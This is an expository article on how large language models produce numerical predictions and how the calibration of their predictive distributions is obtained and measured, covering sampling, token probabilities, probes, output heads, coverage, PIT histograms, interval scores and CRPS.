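# Calibration of numerical predictions from large language models

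## How a language model predicts a number, and what calibration means

A large language model generates text one fragment at a time, and that text can be a number. Researchers use such models for regression, which means estimating a real-valued quantity from a description of an object, such as a molecule's solubility from its chemical structure or a program's running time from its source code. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to possible values match how often those values turn out to be true. A calibrated model's 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

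Akhauri, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Language Models for Code*, trained a model of 300 million parameters that takes the source code of a program and estimates how much memory the program occupies at its peak. One of their examples concerns two Python solutions to the same exercise. The first loops over two lists and stores almost nothing, while the second builds hash tables. For the first, the model's estimate was 5,488 bytes against a measured 5,464. For the second it was 10,489.5 against 9,672. Neither estimate is a single output. The same model, given the same program 64 times, can return many different numbers, and Akhauri and colleagues took the median. (The half byte is probably a trace of this, since the median of an even number of values lies midway between the two in the middle.)

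The median discards most of the information in the 64 numbers, including how widely they spread. If all the numbers for the second program had been within 50 bytes of the median, 10,489.5, the model would have assigned almost no probability to the true value. If they had ranged from 8,000 to 13,000 with the same median, the spread would have shown that the estimate was uncertain.

### From tokens to a distribution

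A language model works with tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary of text fragments. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Vocabularies built for prose split numbers irregularly, so 123 may be one token while 124 takes two, as Krishnamurthy (2026) notes in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*. Akhauri and colleagues avoided this with a vocabulary made for numbers, in which 72.5 becomes six tokens: a plus sign, then a minus sign and a 1 for the exponent, then the digits 7, 2 and 5, which together stand for 725 × 10⁻¹. Their software also blocks any token that would not continue a valid number.

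It is unclear how much the special vocabulary matters. When Akhauri and colleagues fine-tuned two small general-purpose models to write ordinary text, the outputs often contained units or malformed numbers. The rank correlation between predicted and true memory use was below 0.2, compared with about 0.9 for the special design. A rank correlation of 1 means that the predictions put the programs in the right order. But *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.93 on the same kind of data for a larger general-purpose model, with four billion parameters, that writes its answer as plain text.

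Under either scheme, the probability of a number is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. *Decoding-based Regression* (Song and Bahri, 2025) represents this as a tree. Suppose that, for numbers of a fixed length, a model gives 5 a probability of 0.8 as the first digit and then gives 4 a probability of 0.5 as the second. The numbers beginning with 54 then have a total probability of 0.4, which the next digit divides among ten narrower ranges. The length has to be known because 120 and 1,250 also begin with the digits 12. For this reason, *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) puts an end mark after every number.

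Repeated samples for the same input therefore come from one fixed distribution over numbers, called the predictive distribution. It consists of the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible values of the quantity, given that input. A histogram of the samples approximates this distribution, and the approximation improves with more samples. Requeima and colleagues drew 50 samples per input, and Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) drew 100 in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*.

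The temperature, τ, is a setting that changes the distribution without changing the model. Before each draw, the software raises every token probability to the power 1/τ and divides by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 1. Suppose three candidate digits have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At τ = 1 these stay the same, which gives the distribution that training produced. At τ = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As τ approaches zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Because users can narrow or widen the samples by changing τ, any calibration figure applies to a model together with its sampling settings.

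### Reducing the distribution to one number

Most users want a point estimate, which is a single number that summarises a predictive distribution. The right summary depends on how the user measures error. For example, if a distribution gives 10 a probability of 0.4, 20 a probability of 0.3 and 60 a probability of 0.3, its mode (the most likely value) is 10, its median is 20 and its mean is 28.

| Answer given | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
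|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (mode) | 780 | 18 | 40% |
| 20 (median) | 520 | 16 | 30% |
| 28 (mean) | 456 | 19.2 | 0% |

Each answer is best in one column, and this holds for any distribution for which the quantities exist. The expected squared error of an answer a is (a − μ)² plus the variance of the distribution, where μ is the mean. The variance does not depend on a, so the best answer is a = μ. For absolute error, raising the answer slightly brings it closer to every value above it and takes it further from every value below. This reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the answer, so the best answer is the median. For exact matches, the expected score is the probability of the value given, which is highest at the mode.

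Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a mismatch between the reported statistic and the error measure can make an uninformed forecaster look better than an informed one. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, a "statistician" who knew the true distribution for each day reported its mean, while a "pessimist" reported 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower absolute error, 0.96 versus 0.97. The daily distributions were strongly skewed, with a median less than half the mean, and when the statistician reported the median instead, the error fell to 0.86. On this argument, "best prediction" has no definite meaning unless the error measure is specified.

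Greedy decoding does not reliably give any of the three summaries. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.55 to numbers starting with 5, spread evenly over 50 to 59, and the remaining 0.45 to 60. Greedy decoding picks 5 as the first digit, so it outputs a number with a probability of 0.055, although 60 is about eight times as likely.

The mean can be misleading when the tokens include an exponent. Song and Bahri point out that an error in one early token can shift the number by orders of magnitude, so a model can have a tiny chance of producing an enormous outlier. If 63 samples are 5,500 and one is 5,500,000, the mean is about 91,000, while the median is still 5,500.

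### Spread, calibration and sharpness

The spread of the predictive distribution for one input is its width, which researchers usually report as a standard deviation (SD). A point estimate does not include the spread, so the usual measures of accuracy cannot detect when the spread is wrong.

Two predictors can have the same error but differ in calibration. Suppose both give the same point estimates for ten programs, and the true values differ from the estimates by −20, −13, −9, −6, −2, 1, 4, 8, 12 and 18 kilobytes. Both have a mean absolute error of 9.3 kilobytes. The first predictor attaches a 90% interval of ±3 kilobytes to every estimate, and the second attaches ±19. The first predictor's intervals contain the true value in two cases out of ten, and the second's contain it in nine. The share of intervals that contain the true value is called their coverage. Ten cases are far too few to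 establish coverage, but if the pattern persisted over thousands of programs, the second predictor would be calibrated at the 90% level and the first would be grossly overconfident. A third predictor with intervals of ±200 kilobytes would be underconfident, because its "90%" intervals would always contain the true value.

Good coverage alone does not make a forecast informative. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compared hypothetical weather forecasters. Each day's state μ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster observes μ and reports the second distribution. The climatological forecaster always reports the long-run distribution of outcomes, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters' 90% intervals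 contain the outcome 90% of the time, but only the ideal forecaster's intervals change with the day's state, and they are narrower, at 3.3 units wide compared with 4.7.

Sharpness is the name for this narrowness. It is a property of the forecasts alone, whatever the truth turns out to be, whereas calibration is a joint property of forecasts and outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration, and proper scoring rules combine the two in one number. (Some authors use "calibration" for a different skill: *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) concerns whether a model asked to sample from a given distribution does so.)

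### Noise and ignorance

A predictive distribution may be wide for two reasons. The outcome may vary between repeated measurements, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. Or the outcome may be fixed, but the predictor lacks the information or skill to determine it, which is called epistemic uncertainty.

Akhauri and colleagues' data contain both kinds. Their second task is to predict the latency of GPU kernels, which are small programs for a graphics processor. Because the timings fluctuate, they timed each kernel in five trials and recorded the median and SD. For peak memory, they ran each Python solution once under a memory tracer and used that single reading as the target, so the target for any given program has no randomness.

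The weather example shows why a memory prediction needs a spread even though its answer is already fixed. The climatological forecaster's variance of 2 consists of 1 for the noise in the outcome and 1 for not knowing μ. A forecaster who does not know μ but reports only the noise, with variance 1, will produce 90% intervals that contain the outcome about 76% of the time. If there is no noise, the outcome equals μ, and each day's answer is fixed before anyone forecasts it. A forecaster who sees μ should then report that one value, but one who does not must still report a variance of 1 to be calibrated.

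A language model is usually somewhere between those two forecasters. Consider all the programs for which its predictions centre on 10,000 bytes. Each program has a definite peak memory use, but the peaks differ between programs, and the model has not extracted the information from the code that would distinguish them. If its predicted distributions are narrower than the spread of those peaks, the true values will fall outside the predicted ranges too often. Park and colleagues observe that for a fixed target the perfect distribution is still a single spike at the correct value. Better training can bring a model closer to that, because training can reduce ignorance but not noise in the outcome. Until a model has learned enough to place the spike correctly, it should spread its probability.

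### One input or many

The spread for one input is easy to confuse with the variation across inputs, because both produce a histogram of numbers from the same model. The spread comes from asking the model about one program many times, while the variation across inputs comes from asking it about many programs.

For the memory task, Park and colleagues trained one model with a score that penalised the squared error of every sampled answer. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the truth, so they varied a great deal from program to program, and largely in the right order. But the spread of its samples for a single program had collapsed to an SD of 0.002 bytes, while its mean absolute error was 29,800 bytes. A few very large programs may account for much of that average error, but they can't plausibly explain a gap of seven orders of magnitude.

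A histogram of predictions pooled over a whole dataset would not reveal this kind of failure. In the weather example, samples pooled over all days have a variance of 2 for both forecasters. For the ideal forecaster, this is the sum of a variance of 1 within each day and a variance of 1 between the daily means of the forecasts. For the climatological forecaster, all of the variance is within each day, because the mean of the forecast never changes.

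### Training stages and pointwise objectives

In pretraining, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives high probability to each next token in a corpus, which Krishnamurthy puts at 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a smaller set of chosen examples. For regression, each example pairs an input with its measured value, written as tokens. Both stages minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct tokens.

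Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own outputs. The software samples several complete outputs, or rollouts, for one input, extracts the number from each and computes a reward. The optimiser then makes the better-rewarded rollouts more probable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each rollout with the others for the same input, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (SD). Suppose the target is 50, four rollouts give 48, 51, 56 and 45, and the reward is minus the squared error. The rewards are −4, −1, −36 and −25, with a mean of −16.5 and an SD of 14.6, so the normalised rewards are 0.86, 1.06, −1.34 and −0.58. The optimiser raises the probability of the first two rollouts and lowers that of the others.

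The reward in this example is what Park and colleagues call a pointwise objective. A pointwise objective scores one number p according to its distance from the target y. The number may be a single decoded rollout, as here, or a single summary, such as a network layer's one estimate per input. Averaging the scores of many rollouts keeps the objective pointwise, because no rollout's score depends on the others' values. GRPO's normalisation also keeps it pointwise, because it shifts and rescales the rewards within a group but each reward still measures one number's distance from the target.

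Cross-entropy also uses one target at a time, but it scores the probability the model gives that target. If the correct string is 5464 and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at a probability of 0.02, the loss is 3.91. The loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on 5465 or on 9000. A pointwise objective, by contrast, measures how far 5465 and 9000 are from the target but does not account for the probability the model gave to either.

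## Ways to obtain a predictive distribution from a language model

Researchers have five main ways to get a predictive distribution from a language model, and they differ mostly in the access they need. Anyone who can send a prompt can ask for an interval or draw repeated samples. Reading token probabilities requires an interface that returns them, and reading the model's internal states requires its weights. Adding a new output layer requires the weights and training examples.

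### Asking for an interval or a distribution

The method that takes the least computation is to ask the model for two numbers, such as the 5th percentile, which the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and the 95th. Together they form a 90% interval, and getting them takes one call and a few extra tokens. Two numbers do not describe the shape of the distribution, so some researchers ask for more quantiles or for a formula.

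*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked each model to give its prediction as a family of distributions and its parameters. The models chose normal distributions for symmetric quantities, beta distributions for proportions and log-normal distributions for skewed quantities such as company valuations. The questions were about averages within unusual groups, such as the mean weight of US adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The paper computed the answers from large datasets and chose the conditions defining each group at random, so that the answers were unlikely to appear in any training text.

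A distribution stated as a formula is convenient because Bayes' rule can combine it with data. Renda and colleagues used five real data points to update the distribution that OpenAI's o4-mini stated. In each of three subject areas, the updated estimate was closer to the truth than an estimate from the five points alone in about 70% of cases. The widths of the stated distributions were less useful because confidence was only weakly related to accuracy for every model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, misinterpreted the units.

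Readers also can't tell from a stated interval where its width comes from. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the model judge one piece of evidence at a time and using a formula to combine the results. After a search agent has collected documents, the method sets a prior, which is a distribution for the quantity before the documents are considered. The prior comes from historical figures if a reliable series exists, and otherwise from a separate call to the model. The model then reads each document separately and extracts a value for the quantity. Software assigns that value a standard deviation based on how strong the model rates the evidence and how well repeated calls agree. For numerical targets, the method treats the prior and each piece of evidence as normal distributions, so Bayes' rule reduces to averaging their means, each weighted by one divided by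 its variance.

Suppose the prior for next year's silver deficit has a mean of 100 million ounces and an SD of 30. One document points to 130 with an SD of 30, and another points to 120 with an SD of 15. The weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 4, so the combined mean is (100 + 130 + 4 × 120)/6, or about 118. The combined variance is 900/6 = 150, which gives an SD of 12.2 and a 90% interval from 98 to 138.

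This calculation assumes that the documents are independent. If two more websites repeat the second document's figure and the software counts all three, the SD falls to 8.0, although the copies add no information. LEAP therefore groups documents by their underlying source and keeps one from each group. A plain normal update also fails to widen the interval when documents disagree. If the two documents had pointed to 40 and 200, the SD would still be 12.2. Both values would pass LEAP's outlier check, which removes only values more than four prior SDs from the prior mean.

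Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt that contained the same evidence and asked for a number with an uncertainty range. They scored numerical forecasts with a normalised version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole distribution with the outcome. Lower scores are better. LEAP lowered the score for all five models, from 0.541 to 0.020 for GPT-5.4-mini but only from 0.259 to 0.258 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

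Some of LEAP's benefit comes from the prior. On a diagnostic subset of the questions, LEAP raised a composite accuracy score from 0.651 to 0.728, while adding the same prior to the single prompt raised it to 0.674. LEAP used about twice as many tokens as the single prompt, but averaging two single-prompt forecasts, which takes a similar number of tokens, gave no further gain. The calibration tests compared the model's confidence in its top option with its accuracy and did not measure the coverage of LEAP's numerical intervals.

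### Sampling many answers

Sampling also needs only ordinary prompts. The user runs the same prompt many times, discards any output that is not a number, sorts the rest and reads off the percentiles. Requeima and colleagues established much of the procedure in 2024 with open models such as Llama-2 and Mixtral, without fine-tuning. Their prompts listed known pairs of inputs and outputs, sometimes with a written description of the problem, and ended with a new input. Predictions improved when the examples most similar to the new input came last.

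To predict several quantities, they either sampled each one separately or appended each sampled value to the prompt before sampling the next. Appending captures dependence between the quantities, which matters for a total such as a week's rainfall. In their tests, it gave the true values higher probability than separate sampling did, although the distribution depends on the order in which the quantities are sampled. With Mixtral, appending also gave the true values higher probability than a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for regression with uncertainty, on 10 of 12 synthetic functions.

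Too few samples make an interval too narrow even when the model's distribution is perfect. A set of n independent samples divides the distribution into n + 1 gaps, each containing 1/(n + 1) of the probability on average. The range from the smallest sample to the largest covers n − 1 of these gaps, so on average it contains 90% of the distribution with 19 samples (18/20) but only 78% with 8 samples (7/9).

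How long sampling takes depends on whether the samples can run in parallel. On one H100 graphics processor, Piskorz and colleagues drew one sample from Llama-2-7B in 1.59 seconds and 100 samples in 3.28 seconds. Computation still grows in proportion to the number of samples, as does the number of output tokens that users of commercial models pay for.

Samples can also contain rare, enormous errors from a wrong exponent token. Akhauri and colleagues' format represents 5,460 as 546 × 10¹, so an exponent of 7 instead of 1 gives 5.46 billion. Suppose this error has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model's other answers are all close to 5,460. The error raises the mean of the distribution to about 5.5 million (0.001 × 5.46 billion). About 94% of sets of 64 samples contain no wrong exponent and have a mean near 5,460, but in the other 6% the mean is at least 85 million. The median hardly moves,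 because it depends only on how many values lie on each side. In the full distribution, the error shifts it from the 50th percentile of the correct answers to the 50.05th. The 5th and 95th percentiles are almost as stable, but the SD is not. Percentiles are therefore a safer basis for intervals than the mean and SD.

Song and Bahri suggest several ways to suppress such errors, including a lower temperature, number formats that tolerate a corrupted token, and top-p sampling. A top-p of 0.95 keeps only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches 95%. This removes most stray exponents, but it also cuts off the tails of the distribution at every digit. Requeima and colleagues sometimes saw extreme values without a cut-off, but they still computed probabilities without one because this was closest to the model's own distribution.

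### Reading token probabilities

If the interface reports token probabilities, the user can compute the distribution without drawing samples. Suppose a model must answer with two digits, and it gives a probability of 0.3 to 4 as the first digit and 0.7 to 5. It also gives probabilities for the second digit after each of these. The probability of 42, for example, is 0.3 multiplied by the probability of 2 after 4.

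| Value | First digit | Second digit, given the first | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 47 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.105 |
| 48 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.180 |
| 49 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.300 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.440 |
| 51 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.650 |
| 52 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.825 |
| 53 | 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.140 | 0.965 |
| 54 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 1.000 |

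The products form a histogram. Its 5th percentile is 47, the first value at which the running total of probability reaches 0.05. Its median is 51 and its 95th percentile is 53. The interval from 47 to 53 contains 92% of the probability rather than 90% because the running total jumps at each whole number. More digits make the bars narrower. Requeima and colleagues divide each bar's probability by its width to obtain a density.

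This histogram took three model calls, one for the first digit and one after each plausible first digit. If all ten digits are possible at each step, a three-digit histogram takes 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 calls. Computing the probability of a single known value is much faster. In one test with 40 target points, Requeima and colleagues spent 81 seconds on sampling and one second on computing the probabilities of the true values. Their histograms from token probabilities also looked similar to their histograms of 1,000 samples.

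Limited access to a model's token probabilities is a common obstacle. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) could apply a token-based method to only one of three commercial models, because the interfaces to the other two did not report enough probabilities.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the token probabilities describe only the answers that might follow that particular reasoning. A second run might reason differently and reach another number, and a histogram from the first run omits this variation. Models that grade text on a numerical scale provide indirect evidence of this problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that averaging the possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities, was more accurate than taking the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With the average,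 grading without written reasoning was more accurate than grading with it in 30 of 40 comparisons, probably because the reasoning had already determined the score and left little information in the probabilities.

### Probing hidden states

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token at every layer. A probe is a small network that estimates a property of the model's output from these states. Piskorz and colleagues tested whether probes could estimate the whole predictive distribution before the model generated any digits.

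In one study, researchers gave Llama-2-7B series of 3 to 40 numbers, separated by commas, and asked for the next number. Most of the series were synthetic, such as noisy sine waves, with values on scales from 1 to 10,000. For each series, they drew 100 samples from the model and recorded the final token's hidden states in the last eight layers (32,768 numbers in total). One part of a probe trained on these states predicted the order of magnitude of the answer, and another predicted the value at that scale. Without this division, errors on the largest numbers would have dominated the training.

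Separate probes predicted the mean, the median and the greedy output, and identified the order of magnitude correctly in more than 90% of cases. For series between −1 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.006 for the mean and the median and 0.015 for the greedy output. The greedy output may be harder to predict because it depends on a sequence of single-token choices rather than on the whole distribution.

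Piskorz and colleagues trained another probe to predict seven percentiles, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th. They used the pinball loss, which penalises overestimates and underestimates of a quantile at different rates. For the 95th percentile, each unit by which the prediction falls short adds 0.95 to the loss, and each unit by which it overshoots adds 0.05. The expected loss is lowest when 95% of the values lie below the prediction.

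On the synthetic series, the probe's 90% intervals contained between 90.5% and 91.3% of the model's own samples. This doesn't measure coverage of the true next values, so an accurate probe of an overconfident model will be overconfident too. Although average coverage was close to 90%, the probe made large errors on some individual series. For data on the smallest scale, the predicted median was off by 0.05 on average, but the 5th and 95th percentiles were each off by 0.40.

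The probe predicted the true next value about as accurately as the mean of 20 to 25 samples. Its mean squared error was 0.0562, compared with 0.0555 for the mean of all 100 samples. The probe took 0.034 seconds, about 1/47 of the time for a single sample.

Training the probe takes a lot of compute because it requires 100 samples for each of tens of thousands of series, and each new model requires a new probe. Probes also transferred imperfectly to new data. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 real series from 31 datasets and trained a probe on a random 80% of them. On the remaining series, its 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples. This coverage fell to 82.1% when the test series came from datasets that were absent from training, and it was 67.7% for a probe trained only on synthetic series.

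In single-layer probes, layer 30 of 32 was the most useful for predicting the mean, while information about the spread appeared to be distributed more evenly across the tested layers, 16 to 32. Combining layers improved predictions of both.

### Adding an output head

An output head is a small network like a probe, but it learns from the true values instead of imitating the distribution that the model already has. It replaces the layer that produces token probabilities, and the rest of the model may stay fixed or train along with it. Prediction then takes one pass through the model. Many heads produce only a point estimate, with no spread. For example, *RELISH* (Su and Lease, 2026) produces point estimates using a head with fewer than four million parameters, and it raised the correlation with the true values by about 10% over the next-best method.

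Song and Bahri describe several heads that produce a distribution. A Gaussian head outputs a mean μ and an SD σ. Its training loss for a true value y is log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²), apart from a constant. If the head gives the same μ and σ to a group of cases, the average loss is lowest when σ² equals their average squared error, so training pushes σ towards the typical size of the errors. But a Gaussian always has one symmetric peak. If the true value must be either 10 or 90, with equal probability, the best fit is centred on 50. A mixture of several Gaussians can instead have a peak at each value.

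A histogram head assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of ranges. It can represent a distribution of any shape, but it cannot predict values outside those ranges, and it needs more data as the number of ranges grows. Generating a number digit by digit divides the same task into smaller steps, since three choices among ten digits pick out one of 1,000 ranges.

A quantile head outputs percentiles directly. *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction* (Vedula, Dhyani et al., 2025) added a head with 200 quantiles to Mistral-7B and trained the whole model with a smoothed pinball loss to predict prices from descriptions of Amazon products, used cars and boats. The paper measured calibration by comparing each quantile's nominal level with the share of true prices below the predicted quantile. The average gap was 4.2 percentage points for products, 5.4 for cars and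 7.6 for boats, which had only 8,000 training examples compared with 350,000 or more for the others.

A much simpler method, which used the prices of the product listings most similar to the new one as the distribution, was better calibrated, with a gap of about 1 point. But its 95% intervals were on average about six times as wide as the price, compared with 0.92 times for the quantile head, so the head's intervals were far more useful despite the larger gap.

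The quantile head also gave better point estimates. Its median was off by 16.9% on average for products, compared with 20.8% for a version of the model trained on squared error. The choice of measure may explain some of this difference, because squared error trains a model to predict the mean, which is not the best prediction under absolute percentage error.

Vedula and colleagues used another language model to remove listings with implausible prices from both the training and test sets, so the intervals did not have to cover most of the errors in real listings. The same type of head worked badly on a smaller model, Phi-3B, whose average gap was about 40 points for cars and 45 for boats.

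### Disagreement between stated, sampled and token-level uncertainty

When a model answers immediately, its samples and token probabilities describe the same distribution, apart from the effects of temperature and top-p, because the software draws the samples from those probabilities. If the model is instead asked to state an interval or distribution, it generates that as new text, which need not match the distribution of its samples.

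A model's stated distribution can be more or less accurate than one derived from its token probabilities or repeated samples. When Epstein and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on rough estimation questions, its stated 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, while intervals from its token probabilities contained it 85% of the time. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), models predicted how a human population would respond in behavioural experiments. For most general-purpose models, the stated distribution was closer to the human one than the distribution of repeated samples was. The main exceptions were models built to simulate human behaviour. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

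The samples may be worse because chat training concentrates probability on one answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested a model on two options with target probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. The ratio between the model's two token probabilities was about 665 to 1 when it was not told the target and about 2.5 million to 1 when it was. Raising the temperature is not a practical way to correct gaps this large. A target with five options required a temperature of at least 56, but the interface allowed a maximum of 2. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes several workarounds, such as having the model write a random string before it answers, and also trains models to sample from the distributions they state.

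However, these failures do not establish that sampled numerical predictions are always too narrow, because drawing from a known distribution is a different task from expressing uncertainty about an unknown number. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that studies of confidence in answers to ordinary questions also disagree, with some favouring stated confidence and others favouring token probabilities or agreement between samples. The ranking can change depending on how researchers measure it, even for identical answers.

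The disagreement may be smaller in more capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) estimated a model's underlying belief about a yes-or-no event from many of its responses, then used that estimate to predict the model's other outputs. In the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the estimate's predictive performance. In weak models, the percentage was much lower.

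## How to measure the calibration of numerical predictions

Calibration is a property of many predictions. A 90% interval that misses the true value may still have been a good one, since one in ten should miss. Measuring calibration therefore requires a test set of inputs that the model did not see in training, with a predictive distribution and a true value for each. Coverage and the probability integral transform check only calibration, while the interval score, pinball loss, CRPS and log score also depend on sharpness. These four scores are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

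### Coverage

Coverage is the fraction of the N test cases in which the true value y lies within the predicted interval from l to u (l ≤ y ≤ u). If a model's real coverage is p, the standard error of the measured coverage is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.9, this is 3 percentage points with 100 cases and about 1 point with 1,000. For 90% intervals, a measured coverage of 86% is therefore compatible with perfect calibration if there are 100 cases, but is more than four standard errors too low if there are 1,000.

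The formula assumes the cases are independent. Akhauri and colleagues' memory data can contain more than one solution to the same exercise, and a model that misjudges an exercise may miss on all its solutions. A test set of 1,000 solutions to 100 exercises could then provide little more information than 100 independent cases.

Coverage doesn't account for the width of the intervals, so a forecaster who knows nothing can reach exactly 90% by giving an infinitely wide interval in nine cases out of ten and an extremely narrow one in the tenth. Coverage also describes only one level at a time, so a model's 90% intervals may be right while its 50% intervals are far too narrow. Counting the misses above and below the interval separately can reveal bias, because a model that tends to predict too low can still reach 90% when all of its misses are above the interval.

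### Coverage within groups

Prediction intervals can have the right coverage overall but be too wide for some cases and too narrow for others. Suppose half of the programs in a test set are easy, with prediction errors that have an SD of 1 kilobyte, and the other half are hard, with an SD of 3 kilobytes. A model that gives every prediction an interval of ±3.84 kilobytes will cover nearly 100% of the easy cases and 80% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. Its user will trust it too little on easy programs and too much on hard ones. Intervals of ±1.64 kilobytes for easy programs and ±4.93 for hard ones would give 90% coverage in both groups and be narrower on average.

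The groups should depend only on what is known before the outcome, such as the type of input or the predicted median. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tests language models on 1,000 forecasting questions, instead groups the questions by the size of the true answer. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Some of this decline could occur even with perfect calibration, because unexpectedly high outcomes are overrepresented among the largest ones. In the weather example, the climatological forecaster's 90% interval, −2.33 to 2.33, is perfectly calibrated but covers no outcomes above 2.33.

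Small groups also produce false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated model's 90% intervals are tested on 1,000 cases split into ten equal groups, coverage in at least one group will be 6 or more points away from 90% nearly half the time.

### The probability integral transform

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks calibration at all levels at once. For each case, it is F(y), the predicted probability of a value at or below the true one. If the model is calibrated, 5% of the true values fall below the predicted 5th percentile, 10% below the 10th, and so on, so the histogram of PIT values is flat from 0 to 1.

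Distributions that are too narrow produce a U-shaped histogram, because too many true values fall in the tails. If every forecast is a normal distribution with the right mean but half the true SD, the lowest and highest tenths of the histogram each contain 26% of the cases, while the two middle tenths contain about 5% each. Distributions that are too wide produce a hump in the middle, and a consistent bias produces a slope.

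When a prediction is a set of samples, the PIT is the share of samples at or below the true value, so 19 samples give 20 possible PIT values. Samples that exactly equal the true value need a rule, because language models often repeat the same number. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tables of data, assigns a PIT of 0.5 when the true value equals a single value that has its own probability. Under this rule, a model that is nearly certain of the right whole number adds to the middle of the histogram, which could look like underconfidence.

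Landsgesell and colleagues also reduce the histogram to one number, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the share of PIT values below any level p and p. For the Gaussian forecasts with half the true SD, the gap is 0.16, since 25% of the PIT values lie below 0.09. The size of the gap is more useful than its statistical significance, because a large enough test set makes even a trivial gap significant.

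A flat histogram is no evidence of sharpness, since even the climatological forecaster has one. A U shape can mean that the forecasts' SDs are too small, but it can also appear when every SD is right. If half of the forecasts are much too high and half are much too low, the true values pile up at both ends. Separate histograms for different groups of inputs can reveal these opposite biases.

### The interval score and pinball loss

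The interval score, or Winkler score, is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the true value. Lower scores are better. For an interval from l to u that should contain the true value with probability 1 − α, the score is u − l if the true value lies inside. If the true value lies outside, the penalty is 2/α times its distance from the nearer end.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the multiplier is 20. Suppose the outcome is 23. The interval [10, 20] has a width of 10 and misses by 3, so its score is 10 + 20 × 3 = 70. The interval [5, 30] has a width of 25 and contains the outcome, so its score is 25. If the outcome had been 15, the scores would have been 10 and 25, and the narrow interval would have been better.

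With this multiplier, a model gets its best expected score by reporting its honest interval. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 20 if the outcome lies above the interval. The best upper end is therefore the point that the outcome has a 5% chance of exceeding. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 5th percentile.

The pinball loss used to train quantile probes and heads can also score a single predicted percentile. For a predicted quantile q at level τ, the loss is τ(y − q) if the true value y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. The interval score is the sum of the pinball losses for the two ends, multiplied by 2/α. For the 90% interval [10, 20] and an outcome of 23, the losses are 0.05 × 13 = 0.65 and 0.95 × 3 = 2.85. Their sum is 3.5, and multiplying it by 20 again gives an interval score of 70.

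Both scores depend only on the quantiles they use. A badly misplaced median does not affect an interval score computed from the 5th and 95th percentiles. A poor interval score can result from intervals that are too wide, too narrow or off centre, so it is best to report coverage and average width next to it. For example, Qin and Andriushchenko found almost the same coverage for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 (74.6% and 75.3%), a difference well within the sampling error for 1,000 questions. But GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score, so its intervals were tighter or its misses were smaller.

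### CRPS and its two estimators

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends pinball loss to the whole distribution. It is twice the average pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. Equivalently, it is the area under the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The most convenient form for samples is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

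where X and X′ are independent draws from the predictive distribution. The first term is the average distance from the draws to the true value, and the second gives credit for spread. If all draws are the same number, the second term vanishes and CRPS equals the absolute error. It therefore has the same units as the quantity and can compare a distribution with a point estimate.

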